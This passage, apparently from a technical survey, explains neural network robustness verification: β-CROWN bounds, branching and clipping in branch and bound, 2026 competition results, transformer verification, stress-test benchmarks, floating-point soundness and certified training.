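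A neuron split also restricts the input, and a simple bound-propagation pass does not use this restriction. Suppose we split on p in the two-neuron example. In the off case, p = 0 and x must be at most −0.5. CROWN bounds q above by 0.25(x + 1), so

m(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.25(x + 1).

Minimising this over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives −0.4, at x = 1, but x = 1 does not belong to the off case.

### How β-CROWN uses the split

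β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings the restriction into the bound. Akinwande and colleagues describe the method as Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. For a neuron in its off case, the verifier adds βz to the lower bound, where β is any number that is at least zero. For a neuron in its on case, it subtracts βz. At every input that belongs to the case, the extra term is zero or negative, so the bound remains valid. At inputs outside the case, the term is positive and raises the bound.

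In the off case for p, z is x + 0.5, and the bound becomes

m(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.25(x + 1) + β(x + 0.5).

With β = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.025. In a deeper network, z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes z backwards along with the other terms. Gradient steps adjust the β values and the slopes α together.

Once every neuron is fixed, finding the lowest margin over any one rival class is a linear program. The β values are the variables of its dual, so the best β values give the exact minimum. They also expose impossible cases. Suppose p is off and q is on, which would require x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. With the same β for both neurons, the extra terms are

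β(x + 0.5) − β(x − 0.5) = β.

The bound can then rise without limit, which correctly reflects that this case contains no inputs.

The two-neuron example also shows how much the choice of neuron matters.

| Split | Bounding method | Off case | On case |
|---|---|---|---|
| On p | CROWN, restriction ignored | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| On p | CROWN with the best β | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| On q | CROWN with the best slope | 0.1 | 1.1 |

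Splitting on p does not improve the best bound here, which was already −0.025 before any split. That bound came from x = −0.5, where the relaxation overestimates q by 0.125, and this error remains after p is fixed. Fixing q removes the error, and the bounds then prove both cases without any β.

A tighter bound for each case can also make up for fewer splits. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps α,β-CROWN's branch and bound but uses a different bound, in which each ReLU split again adds one multiplier, β. To save time, it computes some of the other multipliers once for the original problem and reuses them in every case. On the paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks, the new bound without splitting did better than β-CROWN and another branch-and-bound verifier, which had 150 seconds per problem.

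### Choosing the next neuron

A real network may have thousands of unstable neurons, and a poor choice of which to split near the top of the tree wastes computation because the verifier repeats the same work in both branches. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN is filtered smart branching. It quickly estimates how much each split would help, makes a shortlist, then computes the bounds for each shortlisted split and keeps the best. In the two-neuron example, it would pick q because splitting q gives the better bounds.

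In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test two splits in a row to see whether the first makes the second more useful. This takes a lot of computation, so their version of α,β-CROWN does it only in the first five rounds, with 15 candidates, and then returns to the standard rule.

A split should score higher when it makes progress in both branches, since the verifier has to prove both. In the version for Marabou, a split that stabilizes *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilizes five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8.

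On image classifiers, lookahead made α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound proofs 15% to 24% faster on average, but the number of proofs only rose from 411 to 413. Lookahead helped Marabou more on some problems. On a benchmark of properties defined by patterns of neuron activity, adding lookahead to one of Marabou's existing rules raised the number of problems solved from 30 to 47 out of 235. On the MNIST networks the changes were small, and in two comparisons lookahead solved slightly fewer problems. The extra work saves time mainly on hard problems. It increased the time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and reduced the time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds.

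A verifier can also reuse results from earlier problems. To find the largest safe ε for an image, it must check several regions of different sizes. If a combination of neuron states contains no counterexample in a large region, it contains none in a smaller region inside it. Elsaleh and colleagues store these combinations and use a logic solver to discard matching cases in later problems. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

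### Clipping the region

We can also use the restriction from a split to shrink the box of inputs. When p is off, x is at most −0.5, so we can replace the range −1 to 1 with −1 to −0.5. Then q is off too, and the bound is exactly 0.1. When p is on, x runs from −0.5 to 1, the upper line for q becomes (x + 0.5)/3, and the bound is again 0.1. Splitting on p now completes the proof, though it gained nothing before.

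This is called domain clipping, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues developed it for branch-and-bound verifiers in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). The inequality used for clipping can come from a neuron split or from the bound on the margin. CROWN with default slopes gave

m(x) ≥ 0.35 + 0.75x

for the original two-neuron problem. This is positive whenever x is above about −0.467, so any counterexample must lie between −1 and −0.467. On this smaller range the neuron for q is off, and p's default lower slope changes from 1 to 0 because most of its input range is now negative. The new bound is 0.1. Clipping and bounding again turns an inconclusive result into a proof without any split.

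With many inputs, suppose the linear bound's lowest value on the box is −s, reached at a corner. If input i moves more than s/|A_i| from its value at that corner, the bound is positive whatever the other inputs do, so the verifier can discard that part of the input's range. This shrinks the range only if moving input i alone across it could make the bound positive.

In an image with thousands of pixels, a single pixel rarely has that much influence unless the bound is already close to zero. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore also uses the inequalities to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons directly, by considering only the part of the box that could still contain a counterexample.

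### Trying cheap methods first

Many problems never need branch and bound. α,β-CROWN usually starts with a PGD attack, then computes bounds on the whole region, and begins splitting only if neither settles the problem. The search uses those bounds as its starting values. In Davis and colleagues' tests with the standard branching rule, 206 of the 617 problems α,β-CROWN solved did not need a branch-and-bound proof.

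The same idea helps even without splitting. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues needed 156 minutes to check their MNIST images with only the slower of two incomplete verifiers. The total fell to 72 minutes when they ran the slower verifier only on images that the faster one had not proved robust.

Running times can differ greatly. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) reports tests on computations with attention, the main component of a transformer. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per unit, and α-CROWN took at most 0.7 seconds. A tighter certificate based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, had median times of 10 and 22 seconds in two settings.

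### Where complete verification stands

The 2026 competition is the broadest recent comparison. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost and got no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
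|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600, ahead of Vibecheck's 574. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. Vibecheck fits this description and was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

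SuperSimple, which never splits, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting is only one reason for the difference: α,β-CROWN also adds extra linear constraints and uses mixed-integer programming on small networks, and several benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN can prove alone.

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, the problems took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

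The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of those properties only one pixel could change. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel could change, it settled 160 of 200 problems. Some problems in a deliberately hard set from certifiably trained networks also remained unsolved.

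### How far verification reaches with transformers

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies variable quantities together and applies softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Splitting also helps less with transformers, because a product of variables stays nonlinear after any number of splits, while a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one.

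For example, let x and y have lowest values l_x and l_y. A standard linear lower bound on their product is

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter of its size, but no finite number of splits removes it.

The competition's vision transformer benchmark shows what is feasible. Its two CIFAR-10 classifiers have two or three layers, three attention heads and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image.

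The benchmark excludes images where a strong PGD attack succeeded and images that a CROWN-like pass could easily prove, so a single fast bound does not settle the remaining 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

Another entrant, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would go undetected. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

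Verifiers can solve problems on larger networks with transformer layers if the networks have few inputs. The networks in the competition's image-generation benchmark have up to 68 million parameters, and some include a vision transformer, but only five inputs vary. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 problems.

Much of the 2026 research on attention aims at tighter bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) starts from CROWN's bounds on the attention scores and finds the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average over all scores within those bounds. Raising a score pulls the average towards the value attached to it, so at the minimum, values below the average have their highest allowed scores and values above it have their lowest. A verifier can therefore sort the values and find where to switch from high scores to low ones. For K scores, this takes time proportional to K log K and avoids checking all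 2^K combinations. The experiments use blocks like those in vision transformers.

Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Text raises a further problem because verifiers usually let the vectors that represent words vary continuously. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* treats its inputs this way and acknowledges that the guarantees may have limited practical meaning for language.

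## What makes one robust case harder to prove than another?

When a verifier runs out of time on a trained classifier, it is often unclear whether the classifier is robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument, so a verifier's failure on one of them cannot be due to a lack of robustness. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has settings that make a case harder to verify while keeping it robust. ReluSplitter, by contrast, starts from existing problems, whose answers may be unknown, and makes them harder only by adding unstable neurons.

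### Three networks that are robust by design

The paired-bias construction generalises the two-neuron example, whose margin is 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5). Two neurons receive the same weighted sum s but add different constants to it, b and c, with b > c. Because ReLU never decreases,

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0 for every s.

The correct class's score is a positive constant Γ plus the average of these differences over all pairs, and every rival scores 0. The margin is therefore at least Γ for every input. The two-neuron example has one pair, with s = x, Γ = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5.

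This construction produces loose bounds in verifiers that bound neurons separately. Suppose s lies between −h and h, and the two constants are Δ and −Δ, with Δ smaller than h. Both neurons are unstable, and IBP combines the lowest output of one with the highest output of the other, which gives a lower bound of Γ − (h − Δ) on the margin. In VeriStress-GT, s comes from a convolutional layer that may follow several others. Extra layers can widen the computed range of s, which lowers the bound while the true margin stays at or above Γ. Adding more such pairs does not lower the IBP bound, because the score averages them, but it gives a branch-and-bound verifier more neurons to split.

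The second construction uses mutually exclusive activation patterns. Each pair of ReLU neurons has the inputs

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where x₀ is the original image, w is a list of weights and γ is positive. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ and the neurons are never both off. The network takes the larger output in each pair, and the correct class's score is the lowest of these results. Every rival again scores 0, so the margin is at least the smallest γ. Both neurons are unstable whenever γ is less than ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

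A verifier that treats the two neurons in a pair separately allows both to be off. For example, let a single input x lie between −1 and 1, with x₀ = 0, w = 1 and γ = 0.1. The larger output is 0.1 + |x|, so the exact minimum is 0.1. The network computes the larger of two outputs a and b as b + ReLU(a − b), which IBP bounds between 0 and 2.2. The lower bound of 0 is inconclusive. This bound falls further when the network takes the minimum over several pairs, because the network computes the smaller of r and s as r − ReLU(r − s), and IBP treats the two occurrences of r as independent. With P such pairs, the IBP lower bound is −2.2(P − 1). For 128 pairs, the largest number in the experiment, that is −279.4, although the exact minimum is still 0.1.

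The input-corner construction uses the fact that a convex function over a box reaches its highest value at a corner. A sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights is convex. The designer computes such a sum, h(x), at every corner and sets β to the highest value plus a chosen margin γ. The correct class scores 0 and a rival scores h(x) − β, so the margin is β − h(x), which is at least γ throughout the box.

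Suppose the inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let h = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y). The maximum of h is 2, reached at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). With γ = 0.1, the margin is 2.1 − h, so its exact minimum is 0.1. IBP gives a lower bound of −1.9 because it lets both ReLUs equal 2 at once. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLUs with the upper lines (x + y + 2)/2 and (x − y + 2)/2. These add up to x + 2, which is at most 3, so the bound is −0.9. Both methods lose the information that the two ReLUs reach their maximums at different corners. Steeper ReLUs loosen the bounds without changing the guaranteed margin, so this construction tests how tight a verifier's bounds are.

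### Five measures of difficulty

To compare cases, Troxell and colleagues define a Difficulty Profile, which consists of five measures that do not depend on the internals of any particular verifier:

- **Smallest sampled margin:** the lowest margin among points sampled from the perturbation region, some uniformly and some with a bias towards its boundary.
- **Relative IBP gap:** the smallest sampled margin minus the IBP bound, divided by the size of the smallest sampled margin.
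- **Share of unstable neurons:** the fraction of ReLU neurons that are unstable according to their IBP bounds.
- **Number of distinct local linear behaviours:** the number of different gradients among the sampled points, after scaling and rounding. A gradient lists the margin's slope with respect to each input. The profile records the logarithm of this number.
- **Effective number of sensitive input directions:** the average of (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …) over the sampled points, where g₁, g₂ and so on are the entries of the gradient. This ratio is 1 if the margin depends on one input and r if it depends equally on r inputs.

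The formulas with a division also add a tiny constant to the denominator, so that it is never zero.

In the two-neuron example, the smallest margin is 0.1 and the IBP bound is −0.4, so the relative gap is 0.5/0.1 = 5. When the sampled margin is positive, IBP proves robustness if and only if the relative gap is below 1, ignoring the tiny constant.

The table shows the measures for the small networks above, assuming dense, uniform sampling. It also includes the rewritten version of the two-neuron network, 0.1 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

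| Network | Smallest margin | Relative IBP gap | Unstable neurons | Distinct gradients | Sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example | 0.1 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rewritten version | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 0.5 |
| One activation-pattern pair | 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Two-input corner network | 0.1 | 20 | 100% | 4 | 1.25 |

The number of sensitive directions can be below 1 because flat parts of the margin count as 0. All four networks have the same worst-case margin and only unstable neurons, yet IBP immediately proves one robust and fails on the other three. The first two rows describe the same function, so they can differ only in the relative gap and the share of unstable neurons.

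### What five verifiers could prove

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 constructed cases, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. The table shows how many cases each verifier proved in four of the nine families. For the exact-radius family, the researchers used mixed-integer programming to find the smallest ε at which another class ties with the correct one, then set ε to between half of that value and just under it.

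| Family | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 (unsupported) |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 (unsupported) |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

The zeros for nnenum mean that it could not process those networks, so they tell us nothing about the strength of its bounds.

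The other tools differed most clearly on the activation-pattern family. PyRAT averaged 21 seconds per case and α,β-CROWN averaged 70, while NeuralSAT and Marabou both averaged over 500, counting timeouts as 600 seconds. The five tools did about equally well on paired biases, but even the best left ten cases unproved. On the exact-radius family, NeuralSAT and nnenum did better than PyRAT and α,β-CROWN.

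The researchers also ran two existing benchmarks with a time limit of 360 seconds. On the Oval21 image classifiers, Marabou solved 20 of 30 problems and PyRAT solved only 8, although PyRAT had ranked ahead of Marabou on activation patterns. A case that is hard for one verifier may therefore be easy for another.

All the tests ran on a server's CPUs, without the GPU that α,β-CROWN normally uses, so these results are not directly comparable with the competition's.

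### Which measures go with failure

A case can have many unstable neurons without being hard to prove. Troxell and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective number of sensitive directions was small. This is probably because, when the margin depends on only a few inputs, a few splits can isolate the part of the region that matters.

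Earlier results from an exact solver also suggest that unstable neurons are only part of the explanation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports averages for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Before the main search, the solver used bounds alone to rule out as many of the nine rival classes as possible.

| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Rivals ruled out | Seconds per image |
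|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified bound in the loss | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Larger convolutional, certified bound in the loss | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bound in the loss | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. The last two have about the same number of unstable neurons, yet the smaller network took nearly seven times as long, and the solver could not rule out any of its rival classes in advance. Training can also make a network both more robust and harder to verify. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples usually increased the ε that images could tolerate but generally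 increased the computation needed for verification.

Other failures seem to come from loose bounds. In the fully connected MNIST benchmark, 16 of the 90 problems had relative IBP gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues take this as a sign that extremely loose bounds are the main obstacle. The ratio alone is not enough to confirm this, because it is also large whenever the sampled margin is tiny. A margin of 1 with a bound of −200,000 gives almost the same ratio as a margin of 0.00001 with a bound of −2.

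In Oval21, at most two verifiers could prove each of seven hard problems. All seven had more than 1,000 effective sensitive directions, over twice the highest value in the MNIST benchmark. But the measure cannot exceed the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has only 784, so the comparison partly reflects image size.

The input-corner cases show that loose bounds alone can make a case hard to prove. The verifiers slowed down or timed out as the relative gap grew, even though the researchers found only one local behaviour per case and almost no sensitive directions. The sampled gradients must have been close to zero, since any sizeable gradient counts as at least one sensitive direction. This is not true of every corner network, as the two-input example has four distinct gradients.

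Sampling can make the measures misleading. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which can move the margin up or down by the same amount g. The worst corner of the region lowers the margin by 784g, while a random corner typically changes it by only about √784 × g = 28g. Even thousands of random points could miss most of the possible drop, leaving the smallest sampled margin far too high and distorting the relative gap.

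The measures correlate with timeouts, but their individual effects are hard to isolate because the construction settings that Troxell and colleagues changed often affect several measures at once. Harder activation-pattern cases, for instance, have larger relative gaps, more unstable neurons and more sensitive directions. The researchers also chose the five measures from a longer list, usually dropping candidates weakly related to running time. A fair test of the profile would require cases not used in that selection. The researchers used small networks and repeated few runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how well the measures would predict difficulty on large trained classifiers.

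### Wrong verdicts near a zero margin

When the worst-case margin is close to zero, numerical error can cause a verifier to give a wrong answer rather than no answer. All 225 constructed cases were meant to be robust, but Marabou reported counterexamples for five of them, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, the small violations that a program accepts when it checks a condition. Several tools reported false counterexamples when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius.

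For example, suppose the exact radius is 0.01 and the worst-case margin falls by 2 for each unit of ε. At 99.9% of that radius, the margin is 2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002. The network is robust there, but a program that accepts errors of 0.0001 could wrongly report the worst image as a counterexample.

Some of the constructed cases are more certain to be robust than others. The proofs for paired biases and activation patterns hold for any input, at least in exact arithmetic. The exact radius comes from an optimisation program, which is also subject to rounding error. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, the researchers searched for a point with zero margin from 50 random starts and kept the case if they found none. Like a failed PGD attack, a search that finds no such point does not prove robustness.

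Ordinary programming errors also cause wrong verdicts. A verifier must rule out every rival before it reports a proof. Troxell and colleagues found that a preliminary check in one verifier returned only the result for the last rival examined, so the tool reported a false proof if an earlier rival could win and the last could not. They found the bug using networks they knew were not robust, and the developers have since fixed it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2025) also found bugs in leading verifiers by testing them on networks trained to have hidden counterexamples.

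In the verification competition, accepting a slightly invalid counterexample can turn another tool's correct proof into an apparent error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports scores for the same runs with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox.

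Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs a tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof, and every counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input region. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a tolerance on the input would change the problem, because a property can hold throughout the original region and fail just outside it. The reference program that checks the outputs still rounds, so borderline cases depend on the chosen software and hardware. Under these rules, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 1 from α,β-CROWN. These totals do not separate rounding errors from bugs.

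*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that even a correct proof may not hold for a deployed network. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network's results depend on the precision and order of its calculations.

For ordinary networks, the effect may be very small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that uses a bound on how fast the scores can change and measures perturbations by straight-line distance instead of pixel by pixel. On three normally trained image classifiers running in standard 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificates among the certified test images using a PGD search.

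Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much worse. Murray added a million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the scores almost unchanged. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys small differences, and the later subtraction cannot restore them. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images.

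## How can training make robustness easier to prove?

A network's weights determine both the function it computes and how tightly a verifier can bound that function. Ordinary training depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't favour weights that are easy to bound. Certified training computes a bound at every step and includes it in the loss, so each update can tighten the bound as well as change the function.

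### Why training on attacks is not enough

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier more robust. For each training image, the training program runs an attack such as PGD and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the image the attack found. The loss is normally cross-entropy. If m_i is the correct class's score minus the score of rival i, then

loss = ln(1 + sum over rivals i of e^(−m_i)),

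which falls as the correct class pulls ahead of its rivals. Replacing each m_i with a certified lower bound gives the certified loss, and

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss,

where the worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation region.

The adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs, so the relaxation gap does not affect it. In the earlier example, two cancelling copies of a neuron, with weights of 10 and −10, lowered the IBP bound on the rewritten two-neuron network from 0.1 to −14.9 without changing its function. If the weights are instead c and −c, where c is a positive number that training can adjust, the IBP bound is 0.1 − 1.5c.

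| c | Exact worst-case margin | Adversarial loss | IBP bound | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −14.9 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.4 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The adversarial loss is the same in every row, so adversarial training does not favor any value of c. The certified loss falls as c shrinks, so training on it removes the cancelling pair.

Large networks show the same problem. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, adversarially trained a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, 74.0% of the test images survived a PGD attack. With a time limit of 300 seconds, however, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 1.5% of the images it checked. On a smaller network, the figures were 63.0% and 36.7%. Adversarial training can therefore produce a partly certifiable network, but not reliably.

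### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of two losses:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss from IBP).

If the certified part is below ln 2 (about 0.69) for an image, the terms e^(−m_i) add up to less than 1. Every lower bound m_i is then positive, which proves that the network is robust at that image.

Training on this loss at full strength from the start often fails. The IBP bounds are so loose at random initial weights that training on them alone frequently diverges, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to its target while lowering κ from 1 to ½. When they tested the parts of their method separately, they found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. The target can also be larger than the ε used for testing. Their best MNIST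 network for testing at ε = 0.1 was trained with ε = 0.2.

They compared IBP's results with those of their time-limited exact solver to find out how loose IBP still was after training. The table gives the share of test images that were misclassified or not proved robust.

| Dataset | ε | IBP | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |

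On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the exact solver proved only another 0.16% of the images robust beyond those IBP had certified. IBP is usually far too loose for an ordinary network, but training had produced weights for which it was nearly as good as an exact method. These weights suit IBP in particular, and as we saw earlier, CROWN with its default slopes can fail on most of the images that IBP certifies in such a network.

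IBP is also fast enough to run at every training step. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training set took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for a method based on linear relaxation.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to make early training more stable. It uses the compromise described earlier, bounding the hidden neurons with IBP and only the margins with a backward CROWN pass. That pass takes about as long as running the network once per class, or about ten times for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

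The certified loss then uses a weighted average of two lower bounds:

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound).

Both bounds are at or below the true minimum, so their average is too. In most experiments, β starts at 1, when IBP is very loose, and falls to 0 as ε rises.

Zhang and colleagues phase out the linear bound because they suspect that training on it restricts the weights too much when ε is large. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of the weights in its second layer. With an older linear-relaxation method, the weights did not grow and began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, at about the same time as the share of images without a proof started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and this share did not rise much. This fits their suspicion but does not prove that restricting the weights caused the rise in images without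 a proof.

The linear bound is worth keeping for small regions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training, and 46.0% of images were misclassified or unproved, compared with 55.2% for IBP training with the same mix of ordinary and certified loss. Part of this improvement may come from the final check, which also used the tighter bound.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

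A tighter bound can be worse for training, even though it estimates the worst-case loss more accurately. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* when they trained the same MNIST network with five different bounds. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network across a range of ε, so a higher number means a tighter bound.

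| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without phasing out | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is the most puzzling case because it is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. It keeps linear formulas through weighted sums and stable neurons, and replaces only the unstable neurons' outputs with the limits 0 and u that IBP would use. Take the weights with which IBP certifies the most images. hBox certifies all of those images too, so the best weights for hBox must be at least as good. A perfect training method would therefore never do worse with hBox, and its lower result must come from the difficulty of finding good weights. This argument does not extend to CROWN with its default slopes, which can be looser than IBP.

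Jovanović and colleagues found that some of the tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron. Treat its output as a margin:

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1.

For any w up to 1, the exact minimum is 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN's default lower line is flat and the bound is also 1. When w is just above zero, the rule switches to a slope of 1 and the bound drops to w. If training starts at w = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 and rises with w, so gradient steps increase w, and the bound reaches 1 only when w does. Lowering w by 0.01 would have raised the bound to 1 immediately, but the gradient at w = 0.01 does not reflect the jump at zero.

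hBox jumps when a neuron changes from stable to unstable. For the margin ReLU(x + w) − x, it gives the exact minimum, w, as long as w is at least 1. If w falls just below 1, the neuron becomes unstable and hBox replaces its output with 0, so the bound drops from 1 to −1. The IBP bound is looser, but it changes continuously. It is −1 on both sides of this point.

Fast-Lin's bound has no such jumps; in the first example it is (1 + w²)/2. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results of continuous but tight bounds to sensitivity, meaning that the loss bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient is reliable only for a very small step.

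Balauca and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of the weights, each slightly perturbed by normally distributed noise. This smoothing turns a jump into a slope. In the one-neuron example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound has a slope of about −3.4 at w = 0.01, so training would now move w in the right direction.

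The exact average takes too much computation, so they estimated it by sampling. The table gives certified accuracy with and without smoothing.

| Bound used in training | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest bound, CROWN, did best, and IBP fell from first to last. A second way of estimating the average, which uses no gradients of the bound, gave the same ranking. This is good evidence that the roughness of the loss causes much of the problem. But the gain over ordinary IBP training was only 0.65 percentage points, and the amount of smoothing has to be chosen carefully. On one small network, a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left the loss rough, while 5 × 10⁻⁴ made it almost flat.

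### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

The tightness measurements in the puzzle come from an ordinary network, but IBP becomes tighter during training. Mao and colleagues track this change using the earlier measure of tightness, the exact output radius divided by the IBP radius, which is 1 when IBP is exact.

Suppose an input x affects a score through two paths in a linear network, one contributing 2x and the other −x. The exact effect is x, but IBP adds the sizes and gets 3x, so the tightness is ⅓. It would be 1 if both contributions had the same sign. A two-layer linear network has a tightness of 1 on every box exactly when, for each input and score, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign.

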